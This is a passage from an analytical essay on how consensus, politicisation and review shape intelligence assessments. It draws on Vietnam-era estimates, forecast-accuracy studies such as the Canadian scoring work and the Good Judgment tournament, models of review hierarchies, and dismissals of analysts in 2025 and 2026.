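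His argument fits September 11, when leaders had only a general warning, better than it fits the Hamas attack of 2023. The Israeli analyst who recognised Hamas's plan did not know the date, but the bigger problem was that her superiors did not believe her.

### Kent, Kendall and the distance from power

Betts thought that the most serious mistakes were usually made by the officials who read intelligence, and only occasionally by analysts, according to an essay in E-International Relations. In *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), the former CIA analyst Stephen Marrin similarly treats September 11 as more a failure of policy than of intelligence. If leaders cause failures by ignoring analysts, bringing the two closer together could help, but it would also make it easier for leaders to influence the analysis.

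Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* traces this dilemma to the early years of the CIA. Sherman Kent had just published a book arguing that analysts should have a separate institution to protect their objectivity, and then press officials for guidance about what they needed. Kent thought being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close, but he warned that letting officials absorb the analysts might be "too heroic a cure".

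Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch, complained in a review of Kent's book that Kent was preoccupied with prediction. He said Kent treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to the planners. Kendall wanted analysts to tell elected leaders which events the United States could influence. For example, he saw little use in a forecast that Charles de Gaulle would take power in France in six months. He wanted an analysis of what would determine whether de Gaulle did, and how outsiders could affect it.

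Davis doubts that Kent and Kendall had much of a debate, since Kendall's views were far from the mainstream and Kent seems to have ignored his review. But Kendall identified a real problem when he objected that analysts could not research the United States itself, and so never considered alternatives to their own government's policy.

Jervis found this in 1978. The CIA's analysts expected the Shah to crack down, while the American embassy was urging him to continue liberalising. The rules barred analysts from commenting on American policy, and they had accepted this so completely that when Jervis pointed out the contradiction, they were startled and said they had not noticed it.

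A reviewer of a later book by Betts observed in The American Interest (2007) that analysts were penalized heavily if they seemed to have joined the policymakers' team but faced no comparable penalty for being irrelevant, so they had good reason to keep their distance. That distance may also strengthen a consensus, because analysts who seldom deal with outsiders depend mostly on colleagues and managers for approval. Davis thought that CIA analysts became more introverted and self-satisfied in the 1960s and 1970s, after the agency moved to suburban Virginia.

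In the 1980s Robert Gates, then head of CIA analysis, pushed his staff to work more closely with officials. Experienced analysts on Davis's course cited Kent to resist him. At Gates's confirmation hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union, which he denied.

### When leaders want a particular answer

Leaders who dislike an assessment can usually ignore it, which is easier than getting analysts to change it. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), a study of politicisation, Joshua Rovner argued that leaders are most tempted to interfere when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face serious opposition at home. The agencies' endorsement is then valuable because it helps persuade doubters.

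Two of his cases show how this can work through the normal coordination process. In 1967 some CIA analysts thought the communists had around half a million people in fighting or support roles in South Vietnam. The American military command wanted a total below 300,000 because it was telling the public that the enemy was weakening. After months of argument, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, accepted an estimate that left the part-time militias out of the total. Someone reading only the final text would have seen a normal agreement between agencies.

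In 1969 the Nixon administration was promoting a missile defence system and warning that Moscow might be seeking the ability to win a nuclear war with a first strike. A draft estimate called such an attempt highly unlikely. Helms deleted the paragraph after the defence secretary's office objected that it contradicted the secretary's public position. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored the judgement as a dissenting footnote, so in this case the coordination system kept the unwelcome judgement in the estimate.

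Timing is probably the best way to tell politicisation from bureaucratic consensus. A politicised judgement should shift towards leaders' position after they have stated it publicly, without much new evidence. An agency defending its own line should resist pressure to change it from anyone, including the White House. Over Iraq's weapons, analysts denied having changed a judgement under pressure, and some of the main errors predated the push for war.

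### The dismissals of 2025

Events in Washington since 2025 are an unusually direct test of what happens when leaders punish analysis they dislike. In March 2025, President Trump invoked a wartime law to deport Venezuelans, arguing that the gang Tren de Aragua was acting for Venezuela's government. The National Intelligence Council then judged that the government was probably not directing the gang. The FBI partly disagreed, but the agencies otherwise agreed on this conclusion, which contradicted the president.

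The New York Times reported that Joe Kent, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. Soon after its release in May, Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said it was removing people who had politicised intelligence. Fine Day Radio, a local station, linked the dismissals to the assessment in a later account of the war with Iran.

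That August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Associated Press reported. The agency's preliminary assessment was that American strikes on Iran in June had set back its nuclear programme by only a few months, while the president said they had obliterated it. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason for the dismissal. Gabbard also revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials that month.

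Governments can have good reasons to dismiss intelligence officials, and a new administration may honestly believe that its predecessor's appointees were biased. If that were the reason, officials whose errors suited the president should also have lost their jobs. The known cases instead involve judgements that embarrassed him. But there are few such cases, and the fact that a dismissal followed an unwelcome paper does not prove why it happened.

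Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, argued in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that the dismissals and revocations were teaching the agencies "that silence is the only job security". The effect on analysts who kept their jobs is harder to establish than the dismissals themselves, because people who have learned to stay silent usually don't disclose it.

### Who got the war with Iran wrong?

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 7 March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a classified assessment by the National Intelligence Council, citing people familiar with it. The Council had considered a narrow attack on Iran's leaders and a broader one on its institutions. It judged that in either case the clergy and the military would follow their procedures for preserving power, and that the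 fragmented opposition was "unlikely" to take over. The Washington Post and The New York Times had reported details of the same assessment.

Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal finding that Gabbard herself had delivered an assessment before the war that killing Khamenei could bring a more extreme government to power and speed up its pursuit of nuclear weapons. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reports that officials also told the president Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz and attack American forces. By late August, after six months of war and failed diplomacy, Trump was relying on sanctions and a blockade.

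The agencies seem to have kept sending unwelcome judgements after the war began. In May The Washington Post reported on a confidential CIA analysis that found Iran could survive the blockade for at least three to four months before facing more severe hardship. NationofChange's *Leaked CIA analysis undermines Trump administration’s claims of Iranian collapse* (2026), which relays the story, adds that Iran had reportedly kept most of its missile capabilities while officials were declaring victory.

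O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, blamed the failure at each stage on the president's decisions rather than on the agencies. The evidence mostly supports this view. Khamenei's son succeeded his father, much as the Council's forecast of continuity implied, and newspapers described that forecast in the first days of the war, before anyone could know how it would go. If the reports are right, the analysts' warnings reached the president, so the case fails the blockage test.

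Nearly all the evidence comes from anonymous officials, who have reason to show that they gave good advice. The assessments remain secret, so outsiders cannot see how confident the agencies were or what else they predicted. People seldom leak the forecasts they got wrong, so the agencies may have made serious errors about Iran's weapons or its allies that nobody has yet described.

### How punishment produces agreement

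The Council's assessment is also evidence against the simplest version of Curlee's argument, because a few dismissals evidently did not silence the Council at once. Gabbard had dismissed its acting chair nine months before the war, and it still produced a judgement that the White House cannot have welcomed.

On 3 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that some analysts were avoiding assessments that contradicted the White House because they feared retaliation. The CIA had stopped writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council after a feud with Gabbard's office. According to Raw Story's summary of the Reuters account, *9/11 warning signs fly as spy agencies fracture under Trump stress* (2026), the Council had produced less since then, and none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran. The CIA replied that it "participates fully", and an official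 in the director's office said that the Council's output was close to its historical trend.

If the officials are right, leaders have created some of the conformity that the consensus explanation attributes to bureaucrats. Analysts can conform without being ordered to. Jervis once asked the CIA's senior officer for Soviet affairs about a paper arguing that Moscow was very optimistic, and the officer said he had meant it to start a discussion. When Jervis told a working analyst this, the analyst laughed and said that a paper from that level was something "we have to take as established". If analysts defer this readily to a senior colleague who wants debate, they will probably defer more to a president who fires people.

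Punishing bad news also makes good news less informative. Suppose analysts review 100 proposed operations, of which 50 will go badly, and can always tell which. If they report honestly, every reassurance is correct. If fear leads them to endorse 30 of the bad ones, leaders receive 80 reassurances, of which only 50, or about 63%, are correct. Asking more agencies would not help much, because the same fear affects all of them.

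An intelligence failure caused by a leader's earlier decision about whom to dismiss would look like an ordinary failure of consensus. The files would contain a unanimous estimate, few dissents and perhaps an analyst who says afterwards that everyone knew better. Coordination may have worked as intended, with each office accepting the others' drafts because none contained anything to dispute. An investigator who stopped there would recommend reforming the agencies. To find the real cause, the investigator would also have to compare what analysts wrote before and after the dismissals, and find out which papers they had stopped proposing.

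## How accurate are the agencies when someone keeps score?

Most of the evidence comes from failures, but an agency that makes a few terrible mistakes may still be right most of the time. To find out, someone has to collect hundreds of forecasts, wait for the outcomes and score them. American agencies do not do this systematically. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, report that many scholars and officials think critics generalise unfairly from a handful of cases, and that without scores nobody can check whether this is true. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in the agencies resisted measurement and preferred expert reviews of the analysis. Lehner and his colleagues warned that in other complex fields such reviews have often taught lessons that measurement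 shows to be wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which Chang and colleagues used in their accountability experiment, also has a simpler form that gives half as much on yes-or-no questions. It squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

- An analyst gives a coup an 80% chance, and it happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
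- An analyst gives a coup an 80% chance, and it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

On this scale, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score is useful because analysts can expect their best result when they report what they believe. An analyst who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. If the score were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, the same analyst could expect 0.42 for the honest answer and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

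### A Canadian unit's record

The best record of real intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials across the Canadian government. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the division's 15 analysts assigned numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The finished reports did not include these probabilities.

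Two experts from outside the division determined the outcomes. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them. Of the 1,514 numerical forecasts with clear outcomes, 94% were on the right side of even odds. Discrimination, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, was also very good, at 0.94. This means that if someone picked at random one forecast event that happened and one that did not, there was a 94% chance that the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened, counting ties as half.

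The average Brier score was 0.074, which has three parts:

0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

The first number is the score of a forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which such statements came true. The analysts' ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't removed about three-quarters of it. The best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock removed about a fifth by the same measure.

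The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened even less often. The median gap was about 11 percentage points on harder questions and 4 on easier ones, and 7 points on questions that mattered more to policy and 4 on those that mattered less.

This partly fits the idea that fear of blame makes agencies timid, because the analysts were more cautious where a mistake would have had worse consequences. But very few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, where Mandel and Barnes would have expected a cluster if the analysts had cared only about playing safe. The analysts also distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well on the more important questions as on the others. Their forecasts would usually have pointed an official in the right direction, but with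 slightly too little confidence.

Consensus can also make forecasts too cautious when no one is hedging out of fear. Suppose two analysts start from even odds, and each has independent evidence that makes an event 75% likely. Pooling the evidence would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If they only compare their numbers, they will probably settle on 75%, and their joint forecast will be underconfident. This may have happened with the Canadian forecasts, since managers reviewed them and analysts normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting.

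Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of the underconfidence afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by moving 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But the same rule turns a 10% chance of war into zero, which could be disastrous for a government that takes it literally.

### The forecasts nobody could score

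Analysts who wanted to avoid commitment could use words too vague to score, which was easier than writing "fifty-fifty". About 16% of the division's unconditional forecasts had no number because they used terms such as "could" or "might". Of those with a number, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. In total, about a third of the forecasts were left out of the scoring. When Mandel and Barnes counted the vaguely worded ones as 50%, the average score rose only to 0.097, so the main result holds, although readers still got very little from those forecasts.

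*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a later study of forecasts expressed in words, found that a larger share, 1,609 of 3,622 (44%), were too imprecise to translate into probabilities. This imprecision is better evidence of evasion than the underconfidence is, although careless drafting would produce the same result.

The forecasts they could translate were again accurate and underconfident. Mandel and Barnes used two tests to check whether the analysts had mostly predicted easy things, such as that tomorrow would resemble today. Key judgements were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts made with near certainty, which should have been the easiest, were worse than the others at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Neither test is conclusive, but both count against the idea that easy topics explain the results.

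Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and reached the same conclusions. They added that much of the accuracy is lost if readers interpret the probability words in their own way. The good scores therefore apply to the probabilities the analysts had in mind, and officials who saw only the words may have received less accurate forecasts.

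The Canadian work is strong evidence against the view that review by managers and colleagues usually ruins a judgement. However, it covers one small government's analysts, and a division willing to put numbers on its forecasts may be unusually careful. The division also did not have to negotiate its text with seventeen other agencies.

### Did amateurs beat the spies?

The United States has more data on forecasting, but most of it comes from volunteers. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete at predicting world events. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the questions included the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea and the spillover from Syria's civil war. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers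 from around the world, won the competition.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 of the volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The better forecasters tended to stay better, so they were not just lucky. They scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and were more open-minded. Training in probability and working in a team that shared its reasons also helped. Each year the project put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

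The tournament is famous mainly for the claim that these amateurs beat professional analysts who could read secret intelligence. The claim first appeared in November 2013 in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepts. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) repeated the figure with the word "reportedly", which later accounts have often left out.

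*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced the claim to a comparison by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. The analysts in that comparison used a classified prediction market, where intelligence agency employees bet play money on events and the price served as the group's forecast. The market's Brier score was about 0.23, and the project's best method scored about 0.15, roughly 35% lower.

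That method took recent forecasts from a large pool of volunteers, gave more weight to those with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 100%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. The company that grew out of the project later confirmed that the comparison had included no separate pool of superforecasters. Goldstein's team picked the method after seeing the results, although several others scored almost as well. The volunteers' own prediction market was about as accurate as the classified one. A simple average of their forecasts was notably less accurate than the classified market.

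The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that a clever way of combining volunteers' forecasts beat a market of analysts with security clearances. One group of researchers suspects that the same method would also have improved the analysts' forecasts and closed much of the gap. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as putting the lead over the classified market at 25 or 30%. He added that superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin, which again suggests that the two markets were about equally accurate.

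It is still surprising that volunteers with an internet connection could match people with access to secrets. One possible reason is that people give information extra weight because it is secret. Another is that the tournament used only questions that amateurs could research and public events would settle, which left out the subjects on which spies should help most, such as a hidden weapons programme. Analysts may also have treated the market as a break from work and bet on countries they did not know well, whereas the volunteers received gift cards for taking part.

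None of this directly tests coordination, because the classified market bypassed it. Its prices came from individual bets, which other offices could not hold up over wording.

### The market against the published reports

Stastny and Lehner (2018) did compare the market with coordinated analysis, in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 41 well-regarded reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each contained the consensus of analysts from several agencies, who were among the most expert on the subject. Stastny and Lehner turned passages from the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market.

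Because the reports expressed probabilities in words, five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probability each report implied, though not every analyst covered every question. The average error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market, where 0 is perfect. Market users had newer information, but the market's lead was largest on questions posted soonest after the reports were published, and the market was still more accurate when the analysts took recent events into account.

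This looks like evidence that consensus makes forecasts worse, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data using the probabilities that readers had also given themselves before opening each report.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| The report, as readers understood it | 0.252 |
| The classified market on the same day | 0.188 |
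| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five analysts working alone did about as well as the market. The readers' own opinions also influenced how they interpreted the reports. The more accurate a reader's own forecasts, the more accurate the reports appeared, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The best reader had an average score of 0.145 and the worst 0.362, so a different set of readers could have made the reports look much better or worse. Mandel concluded that the study neither proves nor disproves the value of the market.

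At least two readers interpreted the relevant passage for 83 questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. This result does not depend on any assumption about what the reports' writers meant. On those 22 questions, the agencies had agreed on the wording but had not conveyed an agreed judgement to their own colleagues.

Both the reports and the market made events look too likely. Readers judged from the reports that 24 events were 60% to 80% likely, but only 8 of them happened. The researchers based their questions on passages such as a warning that analysts "cannot rule out" that one group might attack another. That phrase protects an agency from blame if the attack comes, but a reader may take it for a serious forecast.

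Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who answered "no" to every question with complete certainty would have had a Brier score of about 0.18. That is about the same as the market's score and clearly better than that of the reports as the readers understood them, but someone answering this way would not have warned of any of the events that happened.

In 32 of the 37 cases where a reader finished a report and moved away from its forecast, the reader became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner took this as a sign that the analysis in the reports was sometimes better than their conclusions. That would fit the consensus explanation, since a committee might keep the evidence but weaken the judgement. But when most events do not happen and most reports overstate the odds, lowering an estimate will usually make it more accurate, whatever the report contains.

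Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If Goldstein's team used the tournament's usual formula, the classified market's 0.23 would be about 0.115 on the scale used here, but the same market scored 0.188 on these questions. The Canadian division's 0.074 could be due to better analysts, better methods or easier questions.

### Overconfident officials, cautious reports

Individual national security officials performed very differently from the Canadian division. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four defence colleges, and each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the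 rest of the world combined.

When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than that knowledge helped.

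They were also too ready to believe whatever statement was in front of them. In one test, half the participants estimated the probability that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the probability that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%. An analyst asked whether a country has a secret weapons programme may lean towards yes for the same reason, without pressure from anyone.

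The overconfidence was at least as bad on questions about the future, and it did not depend on using numbers. Training reduced it. Officials who spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better).

The contrast with Canada has several possible causes. Most of the officials were military officers, not intelligence analysts, and they answered quickly on subjects chosen for them. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, took their time and had to defend their drafts to a manager. Friedman describes the survey as a measure of intuition, which is only the first step in a real assessment.

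If analysts start out as overconfident as these officials, the review that critics blame for diluting good judgements may also remove much false certainty. The Canadian forecasts ended up slightly too cautious, which is usually a less serious mistake. But this effect of review is only a plausible inference, because nobody has followed the same forecasts from an analyst's first guess to the finished report. Coordinated judgements can also be overconfident. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over the years.

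### A good average and a missed war

An agency can have an excellent Brier score and still miss the events that matter most, because the score counts every forecast equally and surprises are rare. For example, an agency might make 1,500 ordinary forecasts with an average score of 0.07, and 500 forecasts about possible shocks, such as coups and invasions, ten of which will happen. If it gives each shock a 2% chance, it is perfectly calibrated and its overall score is 0.057.

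A second agency makes the same ordinary forecasts but has insight into the shocks. It gives twenty possible shocks a 50% chance, including all ten that will happen, and rules out the rest. Its overall score is 0.055. An official comparing the two scores would see almost no difference, although only the second agency gave a useful warning.

The Canadian averages also hide how serious the errors were, because they give a misjudged cabinet reshuffle the same weight as a misjudged revolution. About 90 of the 1,514 forecasts were on the wrong side of even odds. The period ended with the Arab uprisings of 2011, in the region the division covered, but the score of 0.074 does not show whether its analysts foresaw them.

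The way the researchers defined an event also matters. If analysts forecast that a president would not be elected and the president lost, that counted as an event that happened. The analysts' statements came true either about 40% or about 60% of the time, but many of those that came true could have been predictions that nothing would change. An agency could build a good record this way, like the Foreign Office researcher who predicted peace every year.

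Scores also leave out anything that nobody forecast. If analysts never consider that an enemy might attack, or drop the idea in conversation before anyone writes it down, there is no forecast to lower their average. The Canadian study also excluded judgements about the past and present, which made up much of the remaining material in the reports. The 2002 claim that Iraq had chemical weapons was a judgement about the present, so a study with the same rule would not have counted the most damaging false alarm in recent American intelligence.

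## Do other ways of organising analysis work better?

Critics of coordination usually want fewer reviewers, more rival agencies, or people whose job is to disagree. Any of these would let more dissenting judgements through, but the remedy test also depends on how many false alarms they would add.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) uses a simple model to compare two ways of organising people who judge projects. It assumes that anyone who does this will sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve projects on their own, so if one of them rejects a good project, another may still approve it.

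A warning system is a hierarchy if every office must approve each warning, and a polyarchy if each agency can warn the president separately. Suppose each reviewer passes 70% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, and reviewers judge independently. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 draft warnings, of which 20 are true.

| Who decides | Share of true warnings passed | Share of false warnings passed | True warnings issued | False alarms |
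|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 20% | 14 | 196 |
| Two, and both must agree | 49% | 4% | 10 | 39 |
| Two, and either can act alone | 91% | 36% | 18 | 353 |
| Five, and all must agree | 17% | 0.03% | 3 | 0 |
| Any three out of five | 84% | 6% | 17 | 57 |

A second reviewer with a veto removes four-fifths of the false alarms but also stops about four true warnings. If either reviewer can act alone, about four more true warnings get through than with a single reviewer, but so do about 157 more false alarms. Five reviewers in a row, each with a veto, stop nearly everything. Because all the reviewers are equally skilled, removing a layer of review mostly means fewer misses but more false alarms.

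The majority vote in the last row passes more true warnings and fewer false ones than a single reviewer, because it pools five opinions. But the gain is smaller if the reviewers' judgements aren't independent. If all five make identical judgements half the time because they rely on the same source, the majority passes 77% of true warnings and 13% of false ones.

Reviewers in a hierarchy don't have to be timid either. If each of two reviewers knows that the other will check the draft, both could be more lenient. In the signal detection model, equally skilled reviewers could each pass 84% of true warnings and 36% of false ones. Together they would pass 71% of true warnings and 13% of false ones, which is better than either could do alone. Fear of blame tends to make them stricter instead, since it is easier to find out who let a false alarm through than who stopped a true warning.

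In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) considered how much agreement a committee should require, and noted that committees also take up a great deal of people's time. In the example, telling officials the vote would help. A warning backed by at least three of the five reviewers has about a 23% chance of being true, but the chance is 11% if exactly three backed it, 53% if four did and 91% if all five did. An estimate that records who disagreed can keep some of this information, which is lost when everybody negotiates the estimate until they can sign it.

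These are only illustrations. Nobody has measured how many true and false warnings American reviewers pass, so the evidence for any real arrangement has to come from its record.

### A small bureau with a habit of dissent

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research is much smaller than its rivals, but Federal News Network's *The government’s best intelligence entity may not be the agency you think* describes it as an agency that seems to have been right about world events more often than most. The bureau opposed the majority on Vietnam, and in 2002 it dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme. In *The Bureau of Intelligence and Research and Washington Politics*, Beck (2005) asked how it had been accurate in both cases when the other agencies were not, and why it had not convinced them.

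Most of the evidence comes from the Vietnam War. The historian Prados writes in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* that the department's intelligence bureau never had more than about 350 people and had only about a dozen analysts on Southeast Asia. In the early 1960s one person covered South Vietnam and another the North.

In early 1963 the bureau's analysts objected that an already fairly gloomy draft estimate on South Vietnam was not pessimistic enough. John McCone, the CIA's director, ordered a rewrite and told the drafters to interview officials who had served in the country, mainly soldiers and CIA operations officers. The new version forecast great progress. Events soon contradicted it, and that summer a revised estimate included long passages copied from the bureau's reports. McCone apologised to his estimators. Six months earlier he had been right about Cuba when they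 were wrong, so an official who had learned from Cuba to trust him over them would have been wrong about Vietnam.

That October Louis Sarris, the bureau's analyst for South Vietnam, used the American military's own figures to show that the war was going badly. Enemy attacks had risen since July, while the numbers of prisoners, defectors and captured weapons had fallen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara offered to drop the matter if the State Department promised not to issue military appraisals without seeking his department's views. That would have given the Pentagon a say over papers about its own mistakes. Secretary of State Dean Rusk made the promise in writing but never enforced it.

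From late 1964 the agencies wrote a series of special estimates on how Hanoi and Beijing would react to American bombing. The bureau recorded its dissents in them, so readers can compare its forecasts with the majority's.

| Question | Most agencies | The bureau | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would bombing bring concessions from Hanoi? (February 1965) | Yes, to gain a respite | No | Hanoi did not give way, and by June the other agencies agreed with the bureau |
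| Would Chinese fighters operate over North Vietnam? (February 1965) | They might | They probably would | China never openly intervened in the air |
| Had Hanoi and Beijing planned for Chinese air intervention? (September 1965) | Possibly, but doubtful | Almost certainly | They had, but Beijing did not carry out the plan |

The bureau was right about Hanoi and about the planning, but it overestimated the danger from Chinese aircraft. Two of its analysts later conceded that they had perhaps gone too far, but maintained that they were wrong for the right reasons. China did send thousands of troops to North Vietnam, then turned inward during the Cultural Revolution. Prados adds that fear of Chinese intervention made Rusk and others escalate gradually, so the warning may have helped to prevent what it predicted, though it would still count as a false alarm.

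The bureau also missed the Tet Offensive of 1968, as did the other agencies. It had expected an attack on the American base at Khe Sanh, and on the offensive's first day it still thought the base was under threat, despite the attacks on the cities. It then missed the offensive's last wave in August, which other agencies had anticipated.

Time magazine reported in 1971 that the bureau's papers on Vietnam had been right in almost every case. It relied on a review of the papers that the bureau's own director had commissioned. The review's main writers were two former members of the bureau, including Dorothy Avery, who had been its leading analyst on North Vietnam. In the review, which includes the National Security Archive's *Introductory Note*, they called their assessment tentative and said that judgements were often hard to check because the circumstances an analyst had assumed never arose.

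### Why did the bureau dissent so often?

Thomas Hughes, who ran the bureau from 1963 to 1969, commissioned the review. In *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later*, he gives several reasons for the bureau's independence. Its analysts and leaders happened to agree about Vietnam, so he did not have to hide disagreements as the CIA's directors did. The bureau was small enough for the hawks to tolerate and the Pentagon to ignore. The director signed and dated its research papers, and the next morning he briefed the officials who had received them.

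Economic models of reputation suggest that traceable verdicts encourage copying, but Hughes thought signatures made it harder to believe one thing and write another. Both could be true, since signing is less risky when your boss agrees with you. Rusk also helped a great deal. He favoured a more aggressive policy than the bureau's analysis supported, but he never interfered with its papers and made sure they circulated.

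Hughes describes many officials elsewhere in the government who supported the war in public but opposed it in private memoranda to the president. Vice President Hubert Humphrey sent one in February 1965, and President Johnson shut him out of Vietnam policy for the rest of the year. Because such memoranda were confidential, Hughes writes, the doubters often did not know how many others agreed with them. This is some of the clearest evidence of suppressed doubt on the subject, though most of these officials were policymakers, not intelligence analysts.

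Expertise may explain more than size. Sarris covered South Vietnam for thirteen years. In *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*, Abramson (2026), a former analyst at the agency, writes that its staff spend years, often decades, on the same countries. But long experience does not always make people better forecasters. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) cites a study in which cancer researchers with expertise on the topic were no better at predicting which cancer experiments other scientists could reproduce.

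The bureau may also have had a useful bias. Hughes calls its analysis of Vietnam "tenaciously pessimistic", and pessimists tended to be right about a war that the United States lost. But Prados says that the bureau was less alarmed than the military or the CIA about Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s. In the 1960s, according to Washington Monthly, it correctly maintained that Moscow was not testing missiles with several independently targeted warheads. In all these cases it doubted a claim that came from the Pentagon. Someone who simply distrusted the Pentagon would have done well on the same questions, but would have learned nothing about Tet.

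Luck may also explain the bureau's record, because admirers singled it out after seeing its successes. If each of sixteen agencies had an independent one-in-four chance of being right against the majority on a big question, any one agency would have only a one-in-sixteen chance of being right on two such questions, but there would be a 64% chance that at least one agency was right on both. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, since the bureau argued its case on Hanoi for years and gave reasons that turned out to be good. Its record on Iraq was mixed, however, because it accepted that the country had chemical and biological weapons.

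The remedy test would require scoring the bureau and the larger agencies on the same questions, including those on which they agreed. The closest available evidence is the handful of estimates from 1965, in which the bureau gave more true warnings and at least one more false alarm, as one might expect when few people review an estimate. Dissent also had drawbacks. Hughes said in 1991 that the disputes of 1964 and 1965 had made officials impatient and discredited the agencies, and that McNamara started asking for his own estimates.

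A small agency is also fragile. On 11 July 2025 the State Department dismissed six of the bureau's analysts, including five senior ones with an average of 15 years' experience. Abramson writes that one of them was the bureau's only analyst covering US-Russia relations. Unlike the CIA, the bureau has no second person for each subject, so fewer colleagues can dilute an analyst's judgement, but nobody can take over or notice a mistake.

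### One director for all the agencies

The 2004 reform instead moved towards centralisation. According to *Evolution of Intel Reform*, an insider's account, the basic questions were how much central authority the agencies needed and where in the government to put it. The new Director of National Intelligence replaced the CIA's director as the president's main intelligence adviser.

Amy Zegart thought the agencies could not have reformed themselves. In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006), an exchange with two critics, she attributed their lack of preparation for terrorism to an "adaptation failure" after the Cold War. She counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence from commissions and other studies between 1991 and the September 11 attacks. The government had fully carried out 35 of them and done nothing about 268. She gave three reasons: organisations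 cling to their routines and cultures, politicians gain little from rearranging secret agencies, and a divided government gives opponents many chances to block a change.

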